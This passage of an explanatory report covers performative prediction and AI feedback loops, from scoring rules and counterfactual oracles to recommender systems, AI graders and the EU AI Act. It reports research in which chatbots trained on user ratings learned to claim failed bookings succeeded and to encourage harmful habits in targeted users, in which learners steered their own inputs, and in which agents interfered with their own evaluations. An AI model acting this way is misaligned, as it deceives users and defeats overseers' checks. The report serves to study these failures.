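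In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.152 away from the self-consistent one. A forecast would be that far away if it overstated one outcome's probability by about 11 percentage points and understated another's by the same amount. Because the responses were random, the average doesn't indicate how far off real forecasts would be.

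For questions with only two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the best forecast arbitrarily close to honest, as long as the forecaster's influence has a known limit. These rules penalize inaccuracy heavily compared with anything the forecaster could gain by steering the outcome, but the penalties are very uneven. If the slope is at most 0.6 and forecasts must be within one percentage point of the truth, their formula penalizes a small error near a forecast of two-thirds about 150 times as much as the same error near one half. A model trained this way might predict badly wherever the penalties are small. They prove that every rule with such tight accuracy has such uneven penalties, and that no rule can achieve that accuracy with three or more outcomes.

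*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also describes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but in a specific two-outcome model that includes audits.

### When several forecasts would come true

If more than one forecast would come true, an honest forecaster still has to choose between them. Oesterheld and colleagues give a modern version of Merton's bank example, in which a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run. In their formula, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all self-consistent, meaning that each would match the actual probability of a run once published. The 10 and 90 percent forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy has no reason to prefer the 10 percent forecast, which would probably save the bank.

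The forecaster would score even better by exaggerating. If the newspaper forecasts a run with certainty, the formula gives a 94.6 percent chance of one. The expected error is then only 0.054, the lowest possible, so the forecaster gets its best score from a forecast that would almost certainly destroy the bank.

Ordinary retraining removes the reward for steering the outcome, because each update treats outcomes as fixed. In the bank example, the forecast settles at 10 percent if it starts below 60 percent and at 90 percent if it starts above. The system no longer gains by causing a bank run, but an arbitrary starting forecast can still cause one. Retraining therefore replaces deliberate steering with an accidental loop like the lender's.

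### When does training produce steering?

A reward for influencing the outcome matters only if the system learns to exploit it during training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested when a learning system will raise its score by changing its own inputs, although its designers meant it to improve only by predicting better. The paper calls any change that a system causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". Such a change can be harmless or useful, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

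In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting that high adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and lowers the error later. Learners trained in the ordinary way, to reduce their current error, almost never did this.

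The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that had made its own task easier was more likely to be among the best and so to be copied. In large populations, learners often came to make their tasks easier in this way. Success was still measured by prediction error, so designers who checked only that measure wouldn't have noticed the problem.

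Their other test is a game in which defecting raises a learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers its reward by 1 in the next. A learner designed to maximise only its current reward should defect, so cooperation suggests that the design has failed. Population-based training often produced cooperators, even when it selected learners after every round rather than over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, which makes its current reward higher.

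Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed even without a population of learners. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time because its estimates mixed up the effect of its current action with the effect of its usual past actions. Designing a learner to ignore future rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that it will act as if they don't matter.

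One remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so if a learner makes one copy easier, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. This nearly eliminated the problem in both tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news site, where population-based training made recommendations more accurate but also changed the site's audience faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the opportunity. The simulation assumed that readers respond to recommendations, so it provides no evidence about how strongly real readers respond.

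Later experiments on this question seem to be rare. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) uses the same term for a shift that is a side effect, which the system is not rewarded for causing. The system summarises its own summaries of shorter passages, so its inputs differ from those it was trained on.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways steering could arise without anyone training for it directly. A model might search internally for high-scoring forecasts, or competition between companies might favour models that steer, much as population-based training did. A model trained only on past events might also start steering when people begin to act on its forecasts.

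### Why training on past data doesn't settle the matter

When a model learns to predict past events, it can't improve its score by changing the outcomes, because they are already fixed. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) agree in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that such training gives the model no incentive to steer outcomes, but point out that it also doesn't discourage steering, because the data contain no cases in which the model could have affected the outcome.

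Suppose one model forecasts as if nobody will read its answers, while another predicts how readers will react and searches for a forecast that will come true. Both could fit the historical data equally well. They would differ only once people used them, so tests on past data can't show which kind a developer has.

Their example is a model trained on old share prices and news. If traders know that it forecasts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. Each trader is better off selling, even if they would all prefer the price to stay up. Hubinger and colleagues worry that, with much more powerful systems, the most predictable futures could be very bad for people. Readers would presumably refuse to follow a forecast that looked disastrous, but their refusal would favour futures that merely look good to them.

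This worry may be exaggerated, and there is a reasonable argument for thinking so. A model that never considers the effects of its own forecasts does just as well on past data and may be simpler, so training might be more likely to produce it. But a model that predicts people well probably has to represent how they react to forecasts, since its training data describe many such reactions, and applying that knowledge to its own forecasts might add little complexity. I don't think either argument is strong enough to rely on, because nobody can easily say which solution is simpler for a large neural network.

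The protection also weakens if a company keeps retraining the model, because the new records include events that an earlier version influenced, and a close successor could learn from that influence. Asking only about events before the model existed would avoid direct effects but rule out most of the questions people want to ask.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" removes the reward for influencing readers by scoring a system only when it has none:

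1. The system makes a forecast, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
2. In most cases people read the forecast and act on it, but the system gets no score.
3. In the remaining cases, perhaps one in 100, the forecast stays sealed until the outcome is known. The system then gets a score.

The system does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It is no longer a problem that several different forecasts would each come true if read, because an unread forecast can't bring about what it predicts.

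The chance of an event if no one sees the forecast is often not what users need to know. Suppose an event has a 30 percent chance if no forecast appears and a chance of 0.2 + 0.6f if people read forecast f. A system asked to assume that no one will see its forecast should answer 30 percent, but when people read that answer, the chance becomes 38 percent. A doctor may still want this kind of forecast, since it estimates a patient's risk before anyone acts on it, as a holdout group does. A newspaper that wants to tell readers how likely a bank run is after publication needs a forecast that accounts for how they react to it.

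The method also collects data slowly. If one forecast in 100 is sealed, it takes 10,000 forecasts to get 100 scores, and people go without a forecast in those 100 cases.

This method works only if the forecast stays sealed and the draw is random. A system that could leak its forecast, change the draw or alter the recorded outcome could still gain from doing so. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a related method for language models, which asks a model to predict a world where people ignore its output because of a random draw. They are pessimistic about it, partly because other AI systems might predict the ignored output and influence people that way. A capable model might also take such an unusual result as a sign that someone had tampered with the draw. They conclude that it would probably be necessary to ask the model about worlds with no powerful AI systems.

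### Forecasting the result of each action

Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each action people might take. For the lender, the correct answer is that 5 percent of borrowers would default at the low interest rate and 20 percent at the high one. Both numbers stay correct whichever rate the lender charges. The lender can then compare the results and choose a rate, and no longer has to choose between two forecasts that would each come true.

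*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose that many cases always occur without social distancing and never occur with it, and that the government imposes distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above one half. No single probability can be correct, because a forecast above one half leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the government does.

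This requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the listed action. If a gloomy forecast about an operation makes a patient give up on rehabilitation, the forecast also affects the outcome in another way and may no longer have a correct value. Boeken and colleagues admit that the assumption may be hard to justify in practice. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant. A forecast that they won't enjoy one might lead them to order a cheap dish there, so the list of actions would have to include dishes as well as restaurants.

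Even when the assumption holds, an ordinary scoring rule can reward lying. For example, a company might be choosing whether to launch a product in Leeds, where it has a 50 percent chance of success, or in York, where it has a 25 percent chance. It launches wherever the forecast is higher. If the forecaster honestly says 50 and 25 percent, the company picks Leeds, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster says 20 percent for Leeds and 25 percent for York, the company picks York, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the company never launches in Leeds. A bank has the same gap in its evidence about the loans it refuses, but here the forecaster gets a better score by creating the gap.

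Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't generally guarantee correct forecasts in this setting, and they analyse two ways to change the reward.

One approach is to reward the forecaster mainly for the result the company wants, plus a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose it gets 1 for a successful launch and a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − squared error). It then earns 0.65 on average if it is honest and about 0.41 if it lies about Leeds. The bonus must be small enough that the forecaster can't gain by causing a worse launch, so the company has to know a minimum difference in value between its options. The company also has to put a number on what it wants, which is easy for a product launch but very hard for an AI system advising a government. Hubinger and colleagues object that rewarding a predictor for good outcomes essentially turns it into an agent, which the oracle proposal was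 meant to avoid.

The alternative is to penalise inaccuracy but not unpredictability. If n similar cases follow the same action and forecast f, and a share p̂ of them have the outcome, the estimated penalty is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ (n − 1)

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in a small sample. If 3 of 10 cases have the outcome after a forecast of 50 percent, the penalty is 0.04 − 0.023, or about 0.017. The average penalty is (f − p)², so in the table above it is zero for a forecast of 50 percent and 0.04 for a forecast of zero. Because this average depends only on the gap between f and p, the forecaster gains nothing by making events more predictable.

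This method needs at least two comparable outcomes for each action taken, so it can work for loans but not for a single election or war. It also gives every self-consistent forecast a penalty of zero, so someone would still have to choose among the newspaper's forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent. And it doesn't test forecasts for actions that nobody takes.

### Giving every action some chance

In a decision market, people bet on what would happen under each possible action, and the decision-maker uses the resulting forecasts to choose one. Bets about actions that nobody takes can't be settled, so traders have the same opportunity to mislead as the forecaster in the Leeds example.

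In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues published a solution that gives every action some chance of being chosen and divides each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the company launches in the city with the better forecast 90 percent of the time and in the other city 10 percent of the time. A Leeds launch that had a 10 percent chance then counts nine times as much as one that had a 90 percent chance. Whichever city the company favours, the forecaster's expected penalty is the sum of its errors for both cities. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, and saying 20 percent for Leeds raises it to 0.5275. The police patrol example used the same correction.

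Random choices also help with retraining. Boeken and colleagues prove that if every action always has some chance of being chosen, and forecasts affect the outcome only through the actions, then one round of retraining produces correct forecasts for every action. The result assumes enough data and a model that can represent the true probabilities.

In this example, the company launches in the worse city one time in ten. It could reduce that to one in 1,000, but would then wait about 1,000 launches for one test, and that test would have an enormous weight. Hudson notes that decision-makers often can't commit to very bad actions even with a small probability, and may not know the exact probabilities. No government should occasionally start a war to find out whether a forecast about it was honest. But if the government rules out war completely, forecasts about what would happen in a war are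 no longer guaranteed to be honest.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters about each action and scoring each one by how much it beats the others. For two forecasters,

score of A = accuracy of A − accuracy of B

and B gets the opposite score. If A steers the company towards an easy prediction, both forecasters become more accurate and A gains nothing.

Suppose that B honestly gives Leeds 50 percent and A gives it 20 percent. The company uses the higher forecast for each city, so it still chooses Leeds. A's expected squared error is 0.34 and B's is 0.25, so A loses 0.09 and B gains 0.09. If both give Leeds 20 percent, the company chooses York and both score zero. But either one could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about Leeds, so this joint lie isn't stable.

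Exaggerating York's chances doesn't work either. If both forecasters say York has a 60 percent chance, the company launches there. One of them could switch to the honest 25 percent without changing the company's choice, and would gain about 0.12, which the other would lose.

Hudson's main theorem shows that the company chooses its best action in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts. All the forecasters are honest about that action, though they may be somewhat wrong about the other actions. The company doesn't have to try actions at random or tell the forecasters what it values. Another theorem shows that if a scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can give the guarantee. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

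The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If A knows more about York than B does, A can expect to beat B there, so A has a reason to want the company to choose York. The scores add up to zero, so the forecasters can't all score higher by colluding. But copies of the same AI system might share a goal outside the competition and sacrifice their scores for it. Competition also doesn't stop a forecaster from affecting the launch in ways other than influencing which city the company chooses.

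Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately trained models to take account of how their forecasts changed the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Competition increased both kinds of accuracy, and the results kept improving. It also removed steering that a model had already learned. It worked faster when the competing forecasts differed slightly, which is mildly reassuring because the method assumes that the forecasters have identical information. These experiments show that competition can remove an incentive the researcher built in, but not how often ordinary training creates such an incentive.

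A contest in which only the winner gets a prize doesn't have the same effect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that entrants can improve their chance of winning by betting confidently on an important unknown, such as who will win an election, instead of reporting their real uncertainty. If the bet fails, they lose, which they probably would have done anyway. The paper found it unclear whether language models of the time used this strategy. Developers who keep only the best performer of many models could also reward this strategy.

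### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by building a system that has no goals in the world. They call it "Scientist AI" and describe it as a safer alternative to AI agents. One intended use is research on how to build even more capable systems safely.

Under the proposal, developers would train the system on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, so it could not earn a better score by changing events. They could also restrict it to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody acted on its answer. Both precautions should reduce the incentive to influence events, but they have the weaknesses already described. Training on an objective that leaves out the system's influence doesn't determine how the system will behave once it has some,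 and a counterfactual answer can be wrong for the world in which people read it.

Bengio and colleagues present these as ways to reduce the risk, and a developer would still need evidence that the finished system had no goals. High accuracy wouldn't provide it, since a system that influences outcomes to match its predictions can also be very accurate.

A predictor without goals can still cause a self-validating loop. If the lender asks it only for the default rate, a forecast of either 5 or 20 percent could come true, so the lender would have to ask about each interest rate separately and check each answer against borrowers charged that rate.

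## What if the system shapes the people or tests that judge it?

When Monedo lent to randomly chosen applicants, it learned whether they repaid, and its model did not influence whether they did. Many AI systems have no such outcome to check them against. A recommender is supposed to show people things they like and a chatbot to give helpful answers, so operators judge both by clicks, ratings and test scores. If the system changes what people like or affects the test, it also changes the evidence used to judge it.

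This is the hardest kind of loop to correct, because even a good randomised trial doesn't show which system is better. An operator can randomly assign half its users to each of two recommenders and compare how satisfied the two halves are. The trial will measure satisfaction reliably, but the winner may be the recommender that did more to change its users' tastes.

### Recommenders that change what people like

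A recommender can satisfy people by finding what they already like, or by getting them to like something that is easier to supply. Suppose readers with strong political views click more predictably than moderates. A news site that maximises clicks over several months would gain by making moderates more extreme, and those readers might then be happy with their feeds.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated this kind of incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They represent a user's taste as a direction on a circle, and an item engages the user more if its direction is close to that taste. All users' tastes start near 130 degrees and drift towards whatever tastes the users expect the feed to satisfy. Users choose less erratically when their tastes are around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender gets more engagement from users it has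 moved there.

The researchers compared a recommender that maximises immediate engagement with one that maximises long-term engagement. They then scored the items that users chose by three different sets of tastes:

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Tastes at the start | Tastes users would have developed with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
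| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises a mix of all three scores over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

An operator that looked only at engagement would choose the recommender in the middle row, which scores lowest by the other two standards. Training for all three scores at once reduced engagement by about 30 percent but kept users much closer to their original tastes.

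Ideally, an operator would know a recommender's effects before deploying it. The researchers therefore fitted a model to simulated users' past choices to infer how their tastes had changed, then used the model to predict the effects of new recommenders. When they also trained the recommenders on this model, it predicted a combined score of 7.2 for the one that maximised long-term engagement, but the true score was 3.4. For the one that maximised the mix, it predicted 15.2 and the true score was 15.5. The model greatly overrated the worse recommender but still ranked the two correctly.

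The researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would benefit the recommender, which isn't always true on real platforms. Nobody can observe real users' tastes directly, so the method needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. Random recommendations are only a rough substitute for having no recommender.

### Which preferences should count?

The three scores in the table disagree, and giving them equal weight is a value judgement. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked whether any one standard would be satisfactory. They write R_θ for how good events seem to a person in state θ, which includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Most training methods assume that R_θ never changes. If a system can change θ, somebody has to decide which θ to judge it by.

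In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate each one −100, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each one +100. Suppose showing him nothing scores zero.

If each rating counts as Bob gives it at the time, he rates the first conspiracy theory −100, but it converts him and he rates the next two 100 each. The total is 100, so the system does best by converting him. If only his final view counts, one theory is enough for a positive score, because the converted Bob approves of it in retrospect. If his initial view counts, the system does not convert him. But if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist from the start, judging by his initial view would reward the system for keeping him one, and for converting him back if he changed his mind.

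Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a serious objection to each:

| What counts | Main objection |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to satisfy |
| Final preferences | Excuses any influence that the person ends up approving of |
| Initial preferences | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Preferences the person would have developed without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on those preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
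| Preferences at each moment, with a ban on changing how they develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Present preferences, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and some manipulation works in one step |
| One set of preferences that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| All the preferences the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | May also allow nothing but inaction |

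Besides the risk of lock-in, a system that serves people's initial preferences can change those preferences and then ignore the change. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. An AI assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even after he becomes miserable.

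Shortening the period over which a system plans isn't a reliable fix either. Carroll and colleagues prove that a system rewarded for satisfying a person's preferences at each moment will permanently change those preferences if it plans far enough ahead and the change makes the person easier to please in the long run than they could ever be otherwise. Planning only one step ahead removes that incentive but strengthens the incentive to show clickbait, because the user's later disappointment no longer counts.

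The mathematics also can't determine which changes are bad. If the example involved piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could be identical, but many parents would approve of the influence. An outside signal can therefore show how far a system has moved people's preferences, but not whether the move was a mistake. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

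### Beliefs that pass between people and AI

Some beliefs are easier to study than preferences because they can be checked against right answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers labelled 65 percent of new sets as more sad.

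Another 50 people then did the task with the classifier. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change theirs. Before working with the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 50 percent of the time. By the last block of trials, 61 percent of the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's on each trial were "more sad". When other participants saw people's answers instead, their bias didn't grow.

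The classifier exaggerated the original bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When labels are only weakly related to the faces, the best guess is the more common label. The researchers confirmed this by training the classifier on random labels, 53 percent of which were "more sad". It then labelled every set "more sad". When they trained it instead on the correct answers, which they knew from how they had made the faces, it was 96 percent accurate and had a bias of about one percentage point.

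AI's influence can also improve people's judgments. In a separate task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm influenced people as much as the accurate one did, but they thought it had influenced them less. Glickman and Sharot describe the faces experiment as a feedback loop, but nobody trained a second classifier on the newly biased answers, so the experiment tested only one cycle.

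Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, ask what would happen if the loop continued. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown number from their own observations and from an AI system's estimate, which is based on theirs. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. If there are N − 1 people and one AI, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, the group settles on a false belief when

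(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which the group's existing evidence grows each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, it is exactly 1. If it is 1.1, early observations count about 117 times over after 50 round trips, while new ones have only just begun to count, so the early errors never average out. If it is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and everyone converges on the truth. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, so the condition may be harder to meet with millions of users than the number of users suggests.

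They also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people and the authority they consulted. On all four topics, which came from an online debating forum, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. But the simulated people learned only from the authority and never saw new evidence about the topics.

Their evidence from real users is more tentative. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages across about 838,000 conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT models. The trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches to a newer model that had enough data to test. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among GPT-4's users and rose among GPT-3.5's. In a separate analysis of the heaviest users, all six measures of variety pointed downwards after a switch, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues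 call this early-stage evidence and don't know what caused the drops. Less variety also doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became false.

### Training on users' approval

A developer can create a more direct loop by training a chatbot on its users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took a chatbot with ordinary safety training, had another language model rate its answers as users might, retrained the chatbot on the ratings, and repeated the process.

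In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. They gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rated encouragement highly. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from context and behaved properly with everyone else. Someone who read 20 random conversations would have only about a one-in-three chance of seeing any of those users.

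Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests. Those tests, which measure toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), had often missed the problem anyway. They also used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and started talking users out of the trip. The filter had classified too many of those conversations as harmless.

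The researchers admit that one of their four settings is unrealistic. Simulated ratings also can't show how many real users would reward such behaviour. But the researchers cite a separate 2024 study with human raters, in which training on the raters' feedback led models to mislead the raters on factual and coding questions.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers were common among leading chatbots. These answers made ordinary users less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but increased their trust in the chatbot and their preference for it. A developer that measured only approval would count the sycophantic answers as an improvement. The study didn't retrain a chatbot on those users' ratings, so it supports only one part of the loop.

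### Covert and open persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, provide the best evidence that such influence can be weak in ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited people to use it, and after four weeks began an experiment with 3,160 of them. For the next eight weeks, randomly chosen participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, while the rest used the normal version. At the end, some of those who had used the normal version had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

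| | Shift on a three-question scale | Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 95% confidence interval for that support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point | −1.6 to 3.7 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert version mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, though, because even among people who did get the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the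 covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This is reassuring about a company that secretly instructs its chatbot to push one policy, but less so about the loops described above. Glickman and Sharot's participants saw the classifier's answer 300 times in a row, and users who ask a chatbot about their own habits or quarrels bring up the subject themselves. The browser-extension experiment on X also changed attitudes within about a week by reordering posts people saw every day.

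The experiment covered only one issue, which few people feel strongly about, and it used instructions rather than training to make the chatbot persuasive. It also didn't retrain the chatbot on what participants said afterwards. In Qiu and colleagues' model, even a small influence on each person can sustain a feedback loop if there are enough people, so an average effect near zero doesn't rule out a loop.

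### AI models that grade AI models

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive and can't always tell whether an answer is right. These grades are a useful outside signal only if the grader catches the graded model's mistakes.

Suppose two graders each miss 10 percent of wrong answers. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of wrong answers get past both. But if something they have in common makes both miss the same 5 percent, at least that 5 percent will get through, however many similar graders the developer adds.

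Real models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI graders give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Graders may therefore become less independent just as people rely on them more.

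Using a different kind of grader doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with another type of grader, "decision models" from two companies. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The cause is unclear, and some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the people who supplied the reference grades.

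When AI graders share a model's errors, they can make its claims about itself look true. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI graders' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to agree with the model's description of itself, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. A researcher who used only AI graders would have concluded that the self-descriptions were accurate.

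AI graders also tend to favour their own answers. Every grader in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, ranked its own answers higher than outside graders ranked them. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 percent of this bias. But a grader can also choose its own wrong answer by mistake, especially on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing how often a grader picks its own wrong answers with how often it picks equally poor ones from a similar model. If the rates were 40 and 35 percent, only the 5-point difference would count as favouritism.

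A grader that accepts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them, so checking for contradictions can catch some mistakes even when the right answers are unknown. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this check fails when models share an error and apply it consistently, because no contradiction appears.

Systems can also affect a test directly. In 2026, AI agents interfered with their own evaluation, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the independent evaluation group METR. A test score is outside evidence only if the system can't influence how the test produces it. Otherwise, the system is like a forecaster that can improve its score by changing the outcome.

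### What independence remains

People who haven't been exposed to a system's influence can show what its users would have thought without it. Velez and colleagues created such a group by giving randomly chosen participants the normal chatbot, without the hidden instructions. Outsiders who study a popular product usually can't create one, so they have to compare users with non-users, who may be unusual and may still see the product's output. Glickman and Sharot note that AI-generated images circulate widely on social media and news sites, so they may influence people who never use an image generator. If a chatbot moved its users' opinions by 10 points and everyone else's by 6, comparing the two groups would show an effect of only 4 points.

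The same problem affects paid raters, although a model usually has no information about an individual rater and so can't target that person's weaknesses as it could a user's. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that raters may hand their work to AI models or pick up views from using them. Their ratings then become less independent of the models they are supposed to check.

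A system can't change answers recorded before deployment, such as the true mix of expressions in the faces from Glickman and Sharot's study or a user's stated preferences from last year. But test questions can leak into training data, and then a high score may only show that the model has memorised them. Old tests also leave out new situations, and the standard tests that Williams and colleagues used didn't include the vulnerable users whom the chatbot had learned to recognise. Relying on old preferences can lock people into them, even when they have good reasons to change their minds.

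Physical measurements and outside records depend less on anyone's opinion. In the booking task, the airline's records would show that no ticket existed, however satisfied the user was. This works only if the system can't alter the record or the instrument. Such checks also cover only part of what matters, because the airline's records wouldn't show whether the chatbot had talked someone out of a trip for a bad reason. A correct measurement can still describe an outcome that the system caused, such as defaults by the borrowers who were charged a high interest rate.

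Separately built graders are the cheapest option and probably the easiest to overrate. Graders from different companies aren't independent if they learned from much the same text, so a developer has to measure how often they miss the same errors. If all the graders miss the same 5 percent or so of wrong answers, estimating that rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 wrong answers. The developer must find these by other means, such as running a program or checking a physical record, because a sample of errors the graders caught would leave out the ones they all miss.

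## Which laws and institutions could supply the correction?

Operators are usually best placed to collect outside evidence about their models, because they decide who gets a loan, a patrol or a treatment. But they also have reasons not to, since they pay for the experiment while much of the benefit goes to people they have been turning away.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank considers making 500 test loans to applicants its model rejects, and expects to lose €100,000 on them. The model has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about these applicants. If it is wrong, correcting it would earn the bank €500,000 and save the applicants €2 million in more expensive borrowing elsewhere. The bank's expected gain is €50,000, which is less than it expects to lose on the test. Including the applicants' savings raises the expected gain to €250,000, which makes the test clearly worthwhile overall.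 A competitor might also notice from credit records that these people repay, and start lending to them without paying for a test.

The operator's own figures also look good, so a manager who proposes an experiment has to argue that the model may be wrong despite them. If the experiment finds a mistake, the operator may owe compensation to people it treated badly. Some lenders experiment anyway, as Monedo did, because they can profit from customers whom other lenders refuse. A public agency that checks people for fraud doesn't have that incentive.

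### What the EU AI Act requires

A law could change these incentives by requiring evidence that doesn't depend on the model, or by letting a regulator order randomisation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions feedback loops but does neither.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces, applies to "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in lending, education, hiring and policing. If such a system continues to learn after its release, the provider (the company that develops it) must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The provider must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

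*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets the duty as covering only systems that learn online, meaning that they keep updating from new data. This would exclude a model fitted once. Such a model might still come under a separate duty in Article 15 to be appropriately accurate, because feedback can make its predictions worse. But the lender stuck at a 20 percent default rate would meet an accuracy requirement, because its loop makes its predictions match the outcomes. It is also unclear which duty covers a bank that refits its model once a year and leaves it fixed in between.

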